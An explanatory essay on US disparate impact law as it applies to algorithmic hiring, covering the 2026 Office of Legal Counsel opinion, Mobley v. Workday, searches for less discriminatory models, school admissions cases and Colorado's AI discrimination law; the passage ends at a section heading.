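Anti-classification lawyers can defend disparate impact as a way to expose hidden intent, while supporters of anti-subordination regard an unnecessary barrier to a group as a wrong in itself. Griggs gives some support to both accounts. The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, defends the account based on intent. It points out that Duke Power, the employer in Griggs, had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect. The Court compared unfair tests to Aesop's fable of the fox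 and the stork, in which each host serves food in a dish the guest cannot use. The office reads the fable as a story about intent, because the hosts knew what they were doing. But the Court used it to make a point about access, explaining that Congress wanted a vessel from which everyone could drink.

The remedies in the 1991 Act also support the second account. Congress allowed compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. If disparate impact were only a way of proving intent, a worker who won on that basis might expect the same damages as any other victim of intentional discrimination. A defender of the first account can reply that indirect proof would justify a weaker remedy.

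The two accounts differ when a harmful practice has no motive behind it. Suppose a quirk in the training data leads a model to mark down résumés in an old file format. The format has no connection with how well applicants work, but more applicants from B use it. Nobody chose this penalty, so on the first account there is no motive to expose, at least until the company learns of the problem and does nothing. On the second account, the penalty is an unnecessary barrier that the company should remove. Software produces accidental barriers like this more easily than people who write tests do.

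The accounts can also differ over who may sue. In 1981 the US Commission on Civil Rights said that disparate impact could not sensibly be applied to white men. That follows naturally if the purpose is to raise groups with lower standing, but not if it is to expose discrimination, since an employer can discriminate against white men too. The Office of Legal Counsel calls the commission's view wrong. It cites Griggs, which condemned preferences for "any group, minority or majority", and Ames, which did not involve disparate impact. The office still seems to have the better argument here because the statutory wording applies equally to every race.

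The Supreme Court drew on both accounts in Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project (2015), which extended disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act. A non-profit group had complained that Texas approved too many tax credits for low-income housing in Black city neighbourhoods and too few in white suburbs. Justice Kennedy wrote for the majority that disparate impact claims could uncover disguised prejudice and that the Act had a continuing role in producing a more integrated society.

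Kennedy worried that a liability rule based on statistics alone would push housing authorities and developers towards quotas, and would raise "serious constitutional questions". He therefore set limits:

- Challengers must show "robust causality" between a policy and the gap.
- Defendants must have room to explain the valid interest that their policy serves.
- Courts should concentrate on removing the offending practice and should be wary of ordering racial targets.

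He also wrote that mere awareness of race does not condemn a housing authority that uses race-neutral means to reduce racial isolation.

### Federal agencies withdraw

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority (Executive Order 14281). He also told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, to review its pending investigations. In September the EEOC ordered its staff to close all investigations of disparate impact claims.

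One of them concerned Leah Cross, a former Amazon delivery driver. She said the company's delivery quotas left drivers no time for bathroom breaks, and that this affected women more than men. Cross sued the EEOC and lost in November 2025, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. The judge held that she had no standing to challenge an agency's decision to stop investigating, and suggested that she sue Amazon directly. He did not decide whether the new policy was lawful.

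In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, the ban on discrimination by organisations that receive federal funds. It reasoned that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and Congress has never amended it to cover unequal results, as it did with Title VII in 1991. This change may matter more than the EEOC's because private individuals have been unable to sue under Title VI's disparate impact rules since Alexander v. Sandoval (2001), so only the government could enforce them. If a police force that receives Justice Department money uses a risk model with unequal results, the people harmed can no longer ask the department to apply those rules.

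In 2026, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, also abandoned discrimination cases that lack proof of intent. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the agency argued such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

### The opinion of 9 June 2026

EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Office of Legal Counsel whether disparate impact under Title VII was constitutional as the agency applied it. The office replied on 9 June that it was not. Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) quotes Lucas as saying that the opinion would "provide clarity".

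The argument starts from Washington v. Davis and Feeney, in which the Supreme Court held that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal results. Nearly every job requirement excludes more of one group than another, so nearly every employer has reason to fear a claim. The office argues that the easiest way for employers to protect themselves is to watch the racial results and adjust hiring until the gap disappears. The government may not discriminate by race in this way, so it may not pressure private employers into doing it either.

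The office's main example is New Haven's decision to discard its firefighters' exam. In the resulting case, Justice Scalia wrote that the law put a "racial thumb on the scales" and predicted that the Court would one day have to decide whether the law was constitutional.

To avoid striking down part of Title VII, the office reads it as covering only practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination, much as the Supreme Court had read the Voting Rights Act in Callais. It sets three limits and considers all of them necessary:

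1. **Business necessity.** An employer need only show that a practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Courts should presume that background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements are job-related. Racial diversity does not count as a valid purpose.
2. **Causation.** A worker must identify a specific practice and state facts suggesting that it caused the gap, both in the first complaint and at every later stage.
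3. **Alternatives.** A worker must prove that another practice would have a smaller gap and work equally well, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The first limit would change the most. Suppose a company's aptitude test excludes most of group B, and 52% of people who pass it later do well in the job, compared with 50% of those who fail. The company would struggle to show that the test is "significantly related" to job performance, as Griggs required. Under the opinion, the company would start with a presumption in its favour and would probably keep that presumption, because an aptitude test is a plausible way to choose staff, even if this one predicts performance poorly.

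The third limit would also protect many models. If an alternative model selected 140 people from B but produced 318 successes instead of 320, or cost slightly more to run, the company could reject it without raising an inference of discrimination.

The office then rejects two sets of EEOC rules. Under the Uniform Guidelines, an employer whose selection process has a disparate impact normally has to produce a validation study showing that scores predict performance, that a test samples the actual work, or that it measures a trait important to the job. The success rates in the hiring example are evidence of the first kind. The guidelines list 34 essential items of documentation for that kind, 19 for the second and 25 for the third. The office objects that these requirements go far beyond showing a reasonable purpose. It adds that the guidelines make employers find out which part of their process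 causes a gap, although Title VII leaves that to the worker.

The EEOC's affirmative action guidelines let an employer use "goals and timetables" if it had examined its workforce and found actual or likely disparate impact, even if it had not broken the law. The employer could also consider discrimination by other organisations. The office concluded that these rules encouraged racial preferences with no end date, used arbitrary categories such as "Asian" and "Hispanic", and shifted the burden to other workers. By early July, Sullivan & Cromwell had reported that the EEOC had rescinded its affirmative action guidance.

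### Replies to the opinion

Sullivan & Cromwell pointed out that the opinion does not amend Title VII or bind courts. Lawyers interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) said it does not protect employers from private lawsuits or state enforcement. A worker can still file a charge with the EEOC, receive a right-to-sue notice, and go to court under Griggs. The opinion also does not cover age discrimination, because courts do not subject age classifications to strict scrutiny.

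Defenders of disparate impact answer the central objection by arguing that an employer can check whether a test is job-related without giving any group a preference. If a test produces a racial gap, the employer can prove that the test works or drop it for everyone, and neither response gives any applicant a different cut-off. Filling quotas or adjusting scores by race violates other parts of Title VII. New Haven lost its case because it had acted on race without enough evidence.

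The office answers that validation is expensive and employers may quietly choose the cheaper course. That is plausible, and the Supreme Court had the same worry in Wards Cove and Inclusive Communities. But the office relies mostly on New Haven and on judges' warnings, not on figures for how often employers do this. If validation costs are the problem, simpler guidelines would reduce them without protecting tests that barely work.

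The text of the 1991 Act is a bigger problem for the opinion. Congress said it wanted to restore the concept of business necessity from Griggs and other cases before Wards Cove. Yet the office would presume that high school diploma and aptitude test requirements are job-related, and these closely resemble the requirements Duke Power lost over in Griggs. The presumption is rebuttable, so Griggs might still come out the same way, but the court would start from nearly the opposite position.

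Congress also told courts to judge alternative practices by the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before Wards Cove. The office cites Wards Cove for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective, including in cost. It can point out that Wards Cove was quoting a 1988 case, but only four justices had joined that part of the earlier opinion.

The comparison with Callais is also imperfect. The Court relied there on the Fifteenth Amendment's limit to intentional discrimination. That limit does not apply to Title VII's rules for private companies, which rest on Congress's power to regulate commerce. The office can still argue that Congress may not use the commerce power to encourage racial discrimination, but that argument depends on whether disparate impact law does encourage it.

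The current Supreme Court may well accept the office's argument. Legal scholars and lawyers told Bloomberg Government that they saw the opinion as groundwork for asking the justices to reconsider Griggs. The Center for Equal Opportunity, a conservative group, welcomed the opinion as an attack on "identity politics and diversity quotas".

Employers have to decide whether to keep measuring unequal results. Some labour economists said fewer new clients were asking for broad audits, and the EEOC has proposed to stop collecting data on the race and sex of companies' workforces. Dubravka Tosic, an economist who works on discrimination cases, advised employers to keep collecting the data because they would need it to defend themselves in court. Stefanie Camfield, a lawyer for a human resources firm, reminded clients that courts are unlikely to hear cases about today's decisions before Trump's term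 ends, and that the next administration may enforce the law differently.

### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private case is against Workday, a software vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's software and was rejected every time. Some rejections arrived within hours, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (2026), and the plaintiffs take this as a sign that no person reviewed the applications. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race.

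These facts raise suspicion but do not establish a disparate impact. According to the plaintiffs, employers received over 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made over 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If Mobley had a 2% chance of success each time, the chance of 100 straight rejections would be about 13%. Morehouse's name is also weak evidence of the direction of any bias, since Karvonen and Marks found that some language models favoured its graduates. Establishing a disparate impact would require data on how the tools scored different groups.

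Mobley complained to the EEOC in 2021 and sued Workday in February 2023, after the agency dismissed his charge. His difficulty was that Title VII binds employers, employment agencies and unions, and he was not applying to work for Workday. The EEOC, under the previous administration, filed a brief supporting him. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin, of the federal court in San Francisco, let him proceed on the theory that Workday was an "agent" of the employers that used its software. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* attributes the ruling largely to the software's alleged authority. If employers had handed over the traditional job of rejecting and advancing candidates, Workday could be liable for how it did that job. Lin rejected Mobley's claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case depends on disparate impact.

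The agency theory matters because, without it, neither company may be in a good position to fix a harmful model. The employer can say that it bought the software and doesn't know how it works, while the vendor can say that it never rejected anyone. But an employer that uses a score as only one piece of information has not clearly delegated anything.

In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action on the age claims. People have to opt in to such an action, and more than 15,000 have. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), she found that Workday's use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" could count as one unified policy. The standard at that stage is low. Members do not need to have been equally qualified or to have applied for the same jobs, and Workday can challenge the collective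 later.

Several rulings followed in 2026:

- **Bias tests.** On 29 May a magistrate judge held that Workday did not have to hand over the results of its own bias tests. Its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege protected them. Workday did have to produce reports on its own workforce, because it uses the same tools to hire.
- **California law.** On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's employment discrimination statute to continue, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. Under that statute Workday would be directly liable for its own conduct, whether or not its customers were liable too.
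- **Disability and race.** The same day she let one plaintiff argue that the tools inferred illness from clues such as medical leave. She dismissed another plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had not asked permission to add it.
- **Age claims by applicants.** Lin had ruled that job applicants, and not only employees, can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite in other cases. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reported on 6 July that she had refused to let Workday appeal immediately. This is the latest reported ruling in the case.

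The privilege ruling gives vendors a reason to have lawyers run their bias tests, as Maatman and colleagues recommend. But Workday had told the court that it did not use the tests for business purposes, so a vendor that also used its results to improve a product might lose the privilege.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify class actions for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It says that each customer decides whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them, and that two companies built the features using different data. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored most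 of the 15,000 people. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert offered no opinion on causation and did not analyse age because the data did not include it.

These are strong points under the specific-practice rule from Wards Cove, particularly the last. Workday is less convincing when it notes that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that used a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that did not. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would look similar even if the features had lowered the chances of older or Black applicants. A useful comparison would need to cover all applicants to each kind of employer, including those who were hired.

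Lin has scheduled a hearing on both motions for 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday acted as an agent, whether its tools harm any protected group, or whether their scores are job-related.

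## May a developer use group data to choose among models?

An employer with a job-related model can still lose a disparate impact case if the plaintiff finds another model that works as well with a smaller gap between groups. Searching for such a model, called a less discriminatory alternative, requires knowing which applicants belong to which group. Many developers therefore use group data to audit, train or select a model but withhold it from the finished model, so every applicant faces the same rule and cut-off. Lawyers disagree about whether a developer who picks that rule partly for its racial results has treated anyone differently because of race.

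### Why equally accurate models choose different people

In the hiring example, the blind model picks 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the company can expect 320 of these 400 to succeed. Suppose a developer builds a second blind model that uses a short work sample instead of a vocabulary test.

| | Original model | Alternative model |
|---|---|---|
| Hired from A and B | 300, 100 | 280, 120 |
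| Selection rates | 50%, 25% | 47%, 30% |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Expected successes | 320 | 320 |

The alternative model is no more accurate overall. It selects some good workers whom the original model misses, but it also misses others. Suppose both models choose the same 340 people, 260 from A and 80 from B, and about 286 of them would succeed. The original model fills the last 60 places with 40 people from A and 20 from B, while the alternative fills them with 20 from A and 40 from B. Either way, about 34 of those 60 would succeed.

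Switching models therefore takes jobs from 40 people in A and 20 people in B, and gives jobs to 20 others in A. Group-specific thresholds, by contrast, take jobs only from people in A and give jobs only to people in B.

Equally accurate models can differ widely in this way. Of the 1,000 applicants, 360 in A and 170 in B would succeed if hired. Any model that hires 320 people who would succeed and 80 who would fail is equally accurate, whichever groups they come from. In principle, such a model could hire nobody from B, or as many as 250 people (all 170 who would succeed and 80 who would fail). If all 400 people hired would succeed, between 40 and 170 of them would have to come from B. *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) proves more generally that the sizes of the groups and their base rates limit which combinations of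 accuracy and disparity are possible. Real data narrow the range much further.

Models differ because developers make many choices that have no single right answer. *Race-Aware Algorithms* lists several, including what to predict, which records to use, what to do about missing information and which type of model to train. Developers also usually train a model on a random part of the data, and a new draw can change who gets selected even if nothing else does. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

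Black, Koepke, Kim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies using algorithms for jobs, housing or credit should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models. They reason that an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups almost always exists, but that developers are unlikely to find it unless they look. It is plausible that such a model almost always exists, but this doesn't establish how much smaller the gap would be. A model that raised the impact ratio from 0.50 to 0.51 would count as less discriminatory and would change almost nothing.

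Kim describes a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues of an algorithm that chose patients for extra medical help by predicting how much their care would cost. Black patients tended to use less care than equally sick white patients, so they were sicker than white patients with the same score. When the researchers predicted chronic illness instead, the model was about as accurate and the racial gap shrank substantially.

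### How a search works, and where it fails

A company could search for the alternative model in six steps:

1. **Define success.** The company wants as many good workers as possible from 400 hires, and decides to reject any model that finds fewer than 318.
2. **Measure the gap.** It runs the original model on past applicants whose group it knows, and gets an impact ratio of 0.50.
3. **Build candidates.** The developer varies the target, the inputs, the training records and the type of model. Some candidates may also carry a penalty for gaps between groups during training.
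4. **Test them.** The developer runs each candidate on people it did not train on, and discards those that find fewer than 318 good workers.
5. **Choose and test again.** The developer takes the remaining candidate with the smallest gap and tries it on people who played no part in the search.
6. **Deploy and audit.** The finished model runs without group data, and the company checks its results every year.

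Regulators have sometimes ordered work of this kind. In 2022 the US Justice Department settled a case about Facebook's housing advertisements. According to *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Meta had to stop using traits such as race and sex to target the advertisements and develop non-discriminatory alternatives. The article examined 15 American legal actions over algorithms and named the search for an equally accurate, less discriminatory model as one of five problems on which investigators need researchers' help. Two others were missing data on people's groups and limited access to the systems under investigation. A rejected applicant usually has neither the company's data nor its model, so the company can search far more easily than the person who has to prove that an alternative exists. (In the EU, data protection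 law also restricts the collection of some of the data a search needs.)

The second test in step 5 catches lucky results. Suppose a developer tests 50 models on 1,000 past applicants, and every model has a true impact ratio of 0.50. Chance would typically move each measured ratio by about 0.05, so if these errors were unrelated, the luckiest model would score about 0.61. Models tested on the same people share some of their errors, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. More generally, Laufer and colleagues point out that in hindsight, someone can almost always find a model that would have had a smaller gap for a fixed set of people. Showing that the model will also have a smaller gap for the next set is much harder.

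No search can try every possible model, either. There are over a billion ways to choose which of 30 possible inputs to include. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding a model with a smaller gap at a given level of usefulness is NP-hard, so no known method can solve every case quickly. They don't think this excuses companies from looking, because approximate methods often work well enough.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) address part of the problem in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*. For simple linear models, which add up weighted inputs, their method either finds a less discriminatory model that performs as well or certifies that none exists. A certificate would be very useful to a lender accused of not searching hard enough for such a model. But it covers only linear models built from the same inputs. A different type of model, or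 one that uses answers to a new question on the application form, might still discriminate less and perform as well.

It is also unclear how close two models must be to count as equally good. If the company used a model that led it to hire 130 people from B, it might expect 317 good workers among its 400 hires instead of 320. It could not detect that difference in practice, because chance alone moves the number by about 8 in a typical year. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, a debatable difference favours the employer, but the scholars who want a duty to search would probably expect the company to adopt the model.

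Finally, Laufer and colleagues show that an alternative model defined only by business needs can leave consumers worse off, including members of the disadvantaged group. For instance, a lender could narrow its gap in approval rates by approving more loans that end in default, then recover the losses from other customers. Steps 1 and 2 would not detect this because they measure the lender's results and approval rates but not what happens to borrowers.

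### Kim and Hellman on awareness of race

Kim's main argument is that a court should first ask whether the developer discriminated at all. Kim thinks the answer is often no, and that others skipped the question. The legal scholar Jason Bent had argued that a race-aware fairness constraint is disparate treatment, which an employer would have to defend as affirmative action under Weber. Ho and Xiang made a similar assumption about public bodies and looked for a justification in the contracting cases.

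The order matters a great deal in the hiring example. If choosing the alternative model is a remedial preference, the company must show a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, which it probably cannot do. It needs no special justification if the choice is ordinary design.

In Kim's view, courts are suspicious of racial classifications, meaning the use of race in decisions about individuals, especially in a mechanical way that favours one group. They are much less suspicious when officials make a general rule while aware of its racial effects. She gives the example of Texas, which guaranteed university places to pupils in the top tenth of every high school. Many of the schools were racially segregated, and the legislature knew that the plan would bring in more Black and Hispanic students. The Supreme Court raised no concerns about the plan in 2016, when it upheld the University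 of Texas's separate use of race in admissions, although nobody had asked the Court to strike the plan down. Kim also cites Justice Scalia, a firm opponent of racial preferences, who wrote in Croson that a state could favour small or new businesses to help people whom discrimination had shut out of contracting.

The table applies Kim's analysis to several uses of group data and compares it with the view that any choice made to change racial results is discrimination.

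| What the developer does | Kim's analysis | If a racial aim is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Measures selection rates by group | Lawful | Lawful, because measuring changes nobody's result |
| Drops ratings that mark B down for equal work | Lawful | Lawful if the aim is accuracy |
| Predicts a different outcome because the gap is smaller | Lawful | Discrimination |
| Lets software remove inputs until the gap closes | Uncertain | Discrimination |
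| Sets separate cut-offs to equalise selection rates | Probably unlawful | Discrimination |

In uncertain cases, Kim looks at the developer's reasons. A model is harder to defend the more it seems designed to reach racial proportions for their own sake, and easier to defend if the developer can explain each change, for example by showing that an input was unreliable. The alternative model does fairly well on this test. Its impact ratio of 0.64 is far from proportional, and the company can say that a work sample resembles the job more closely than a vocabulary test does.

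Deborah Hellman, a law professor, defends some uses of race in algorithms in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). As Kim summarises her argument, Hellman distinguishes collecting racial data from using it, and generalisations about a racial group from generalisations that merely refer to race. For example, police who follow a witness's description refer to race without assuming anything about what people of that race are like. On this account, collecting racial data is not disparate treatment even if the results later shape policy, because those effects are too remote.

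An audit is plainly a form of data collection. But its effects are harder to call remote when a developer uses the results to pick a different model right away, because that choice decides which 60 people get jobs. The other distinction helps the company more, because in choosing the alternative model the company counts how many people from group B each model would hire but assumes nothing about how people from group B behave.

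Kim goes further than the middle course and argues that even a model that uses race as an input to its decisions does not always discriminate. Such a model may need race to predict accurately, because the same fact can predict different things in different groups, as the employment gap did in an earlier example. One can object on anti-classification grounds that the model gives different answers to people with the same record, but this objection does not apply to the alternative hiring model.

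### The case against choosing by racial result

Opponents say that a neutral rule is no defence if somebody picked it for a racial reason. The Association for Education Fairness, a group of Maryland parents, makes this argument in its *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review admissions to public middle schools. The petition quotes the Court's statement in the Harvard case that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". On this argument, a school that may not reserve places by race also may not get the same result by choosing a neutral measure to produce it.

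The argument is strongest when the company's decision is reversed. Suppose the company was using the alternative model and switched to the original because it would hire fewer people from B. Neither model receives race, and both find 320 good workers. Almost everyone would call this discrimination, and Kim agrees that a developer who uses racial data to find proxies and exclude a group breaks the law, even if the finished model does not receive race. Opponents ask why it should then be lawful to switch from the original to the alternative in order to hire more people from B.

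Kim could answer that an employer may always remove an unnecessary barrier. If the alternative model works just as well, the original model excludes more people in B for no purpose. But the 40 people in A who lose their places can say the same about their own exclusion. An anti-subordination lawyer can answer more simply that one switch lowers the standing of a disadvantaged group and the other raises it, but that difference is irrelevant under anti-classification.

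Kim argues that there is no single correct model, so a rejected applicant has no clear baseline to rely on. That argument also has limits here, because a careful search leaves records. If the company's files contain the original model and its list of 400 names, those 40 people can identify themselves. Kim says the right comparison is with what would have happened if the designer had not taken race into account, and the files may show exactly that. A company faces less risk from such a claim if it compares candidate models on both accuracy and disparity from the start, before any of them is the default.

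The opposing view also has a difficulty, because much ordinary law-making has a racial aim. Legislators passed the Civil Rights Act, for example, because they knew about racial inequality and wanted to reduce it. Opponents therefore need a way to distinguish the aim of removing discrimination from that of changing racial results, and people often have both.

### Courts on neutral rules with racial aims

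The main constitutional test comes from Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp. (1977). A Chicago suburb had refused to rezone land for a racially integrated housing development, and the Supreme Court ruled for the suburb because nobody had proved a racial purpose. The Montgomery County Board of Education's *Brief in Opposition* (2026), which answers the Maryland parents, sets out the evidence that courts consider:

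- the historical background of the decision
- the events that led up to it
- what the decision-makers said
- any departure from normal procedure
- whether the result weighs more heavily on one race

Under this test, a public agency's record of how it searched for a model is important. Comparing candidate models is normal procedure for an agency that does so every time it builds a model. But if the agency reopens a finished project after a manager complains that too many people from A got through, it has created evidence against itself.

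The recent cases concern selective public schools, mostly in places where Asian American pupils did well under the old rules. In 2020, Thomas Jefferson High School for Science and Technology in Fairfax County, Virginia, dropped its entrance exam, guaranteed places to top pupils from each public middle school, and gave credit to applicants from middle schools that had sent it few pupils. JD Supra reports that Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 65–75% to 54%, still above their share of applicants, which was slightly less than half.

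A trial judge found that the school board had meant to change the school's racial make-up at the expense of Asian Americans. In 2023 the Fourth Circuit, the regional federal appeals court, reversed that decision in Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board. In the opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, the court held that the policy had no disparate impact on Asian Americans and that the parents could not prove discriminatory intent. It compared Asian Americans' share of offers with their share of applicants, not with their share of offers under the old rules.

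The Supreme Court declined to hear *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* in February 2024. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, dissented and called the appeals court's reasoning "patently incorrect and dangerous" (Alito, 2024). He objected that it let officials discriminate against any group that was still doing better than others.

The Boston case tested that objection on facts much worse for the city. Boston had changed admissions to its three exam schools, and at a public hearing the chair of the school committee mocked Asian names. The trial judge found that three of the seven members had some racial animus and that the committee had chosen the plan for its effect on racial demographics. The First Circuit still ruled for the city, because the parents could not show that the plan had pushed the affected groups' share of places below the court's benchmark. The Supreme Court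 declined to hear that case too, later in 2024, with Alito and Thomas again dissenting.

Two other appeals courts then disagreed with the benchmark. In a case about New York's specialised high schools, the Second Circuit let a claim continue even though the number of Asian Americans admitted had risen in some years. It reasoned that a policy designed to exclude people by race can still be unlawful if it excludes only some of them. The Third Circuit reasoned similarly in February 2026 in *Sargent v. School District of Philadelphia*. Hardiman (2026) wrote for the panel, which reviewed a policy that favoured pupils from certain zip codes for places at four selective schools. Officials had said that being colour-blind was "not a good thing" and had set a goal of moving towards the make-up of the whole population.

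According to Ogletree Deakins' *Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race*, the court held that a factfinder could treat the zip codes as an unlawful proxy for race. It sent the case back for further fact-finding without striking down the policy. According to a second Ogletree Deakins article, the court also regarded matching the district's demographics as an illegitimate aim. A public body that tells its developers to search for a model until the selection rates are equal could face the same objection.

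### The Montgomery County case

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to settle part of this disagreement in a case about four selective middle schools in Montgomery County, Maryland. After a consultant's report in 2016 criticised racial gaps in admissions, the county began to compare pupils' test scores with those of pupils at schools with similar levels of poverty. It also considered whether a pupil already had equally able classmates. Asian American pupils were concentrated in a few high-performing schools. At one science programme, their share of invitations fell from 45.6% over three years to 31.5% over the next three.

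During the COVID-19 pandemic, the county replaced this system with a lottery. Pupils enter the lottery by scoring at or above the 85th percentile, but the county still calculates percentiles among schools with similar poverty levels. The Association for Education Fairness says that a pupil from one of the richest schools needed a mathematics score at the 93rd percentile district-wide to enter, while one from the poorest needed only the 60th. This method closely resembles the within-group scoring that Congress banned for employment tests, except that school poverty replaces race.

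The Montgomery County Board of Education calls the plan a colour-blind lottery that different officials adopted because the pandemic made the old exam impractical. It adds that Asian Americans' share of places rose at two of the four schools and exceeded their share of applicants at all four. The trial judge found no plausible evidence of a racial purpose behind the lottery. The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal in February 2026 because the parents had not shown a disparate impact under Coalition for TJ.

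The docket for *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education* (2026) shows that the Supreme Court will decide only whether people who challenge a neutral admissions policy must show that their group fared worse overall, compared with its share of applicants. A ruling for the parents could revive their lawsuit, as ABC News' *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions* (2026) explains. The Court has not yet ruled, and the school board's main brief is due on 19 January 2027.

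In the hiring example, suppose a state agency replaces the original model with the alternative because it would hire more people from B. Group A makes up 60% of applicants and would still get 70% of the jobs. If the Supreme Court requires a loss measured against the applicant pool, applicants from A cannot win, whatever the agency's emails show about its motives. They would also lose if the agency chose a blind model with equal selection rates, because A would then get exactly 60% of the jobs. If the Court rejects that requirement, the 40 people in A who lost their places could ask a judge to examine the agency's reasons.

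Opponents would still have to prove a discriminatory purpose. Under Feeney, that means showing that the agency acted because of the harm to a group, not merely in spite of it. The agency would say that it wanted to help B and regretted the effect on A. Opponents would reply that, with only 400 jobs, each extra job for B is one fewer for A, so the agency cannot want one without the other. This point may matter more to developers than the question before the Court, which does not directly cover it.

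The school board also relies on Mullin v. Doe (2026), in which the Supreme Court considered the government's decision to end temporary protection for Haitians in the United States. Officials had made openly derogatory remarks about Haiti and its people, but the Court thought the challengers were unlikely to prove a racial motive because the government had a strong race-neutral explanation. If courts apply that reasoning evenly, a public body that picks a model for its accuracy and can document this should be fairly safe, even if some of its staff welcomed the racial results.

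These are constitutional cases, so they do not directly bind private employers. But Title VII also forbids decisions made because of race, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could affect how disparate impact law applies to employment. If the parents won, a private company that chose the alternative model because of its racial results would have reason to worry.

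### Callais and the search for alternatives

In Callais, the Louisiana voting case, the Supreme Court also set rules for finding an alternative. Voters who challenge a map as discriminatory usually offer another map to show what the state could have done. The Court held that they may not use race as a criterion to draw this map, and that the map must meet all of the state's legitimate aims, including its political ones. The Court considered this fair because computers now make it easy to find such a map if one exists.

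The rule applies to voting maps, and extending it to hiring models is only an analogy. If a court did extend it, the way the developer found the alternative model would probably matter. Adding a penalty for racial gaps during training looks like using race as a criterion in drawing the map. Building a thousand models without any group data and then measuring their results by race looks more acceptable, because the Court described looking for a map with "greater racial balance", which can't be identified without counting voters by race. Building models this way is slower than a direct search and may miss models that the search would find.

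Even then, Callais would help a rejected applicant more than a developer. The rule concerns maps that challengers offer only as evidence. A developer who deploys the model with the best racial balance out of a thousand has used race to make an actual decision, and the Court did not say that a state may choose its map that way.

Requiring an alternative model to meet every aim of the original could also cause many searches for one to fail. An employer might say that it wants good workers with strong vocabulary scores, which would rule out any model that replaces the vocabulary test. Justice Kagan made a similar complaint about states that name a partisan goal no other map can meet. Title VII gives applicants more protection than voters now have, since an employer must first show that a requirement is job-related. How much more depends on whether courts keep the standard from Griggs or accept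 the Office of Legal Counsel's weaker one.

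## What happened when Colorado exempted diversity efforts from its AI discrimination law?

Title VII sets a minimum, and states may regulate hiring software more strictly. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) created a duty to prevent AI systems from discriminating, including through unequal results, but exempted some efforts to increase diversity. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026, and the US Justice Department joined the suit. Colorado replaced the law five weeks after xAI filed, before it had taken effect.

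### The duty and the exemption

The Act covered "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers of these systems and the "deployers" who use them had to take "reasonable care" to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The legislature defined this as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours a person or group because of a protected trait. "Treatment" covers what anti-classification forbids, and "impact" extends the duty to neutral models with unequal results.

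Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system every year. If the state sued a company that had done all this, the court would presume that the company had taken reasonable care.

The definition then left out two uses of AI. A company could use a system for the "sole purpose" of testing itself for discrimination, or of expanding a pool of applicants, customers or participants "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The duty protected members of every group in the same way, but the second exemption depended on why a company treated groups differently. Redressing historical discrimination is an anti-subordination aim. Increasing diversity is less clearly one, since a workforce can lack members of a group that has never had lower standing.

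### The lawsuit and the replacement

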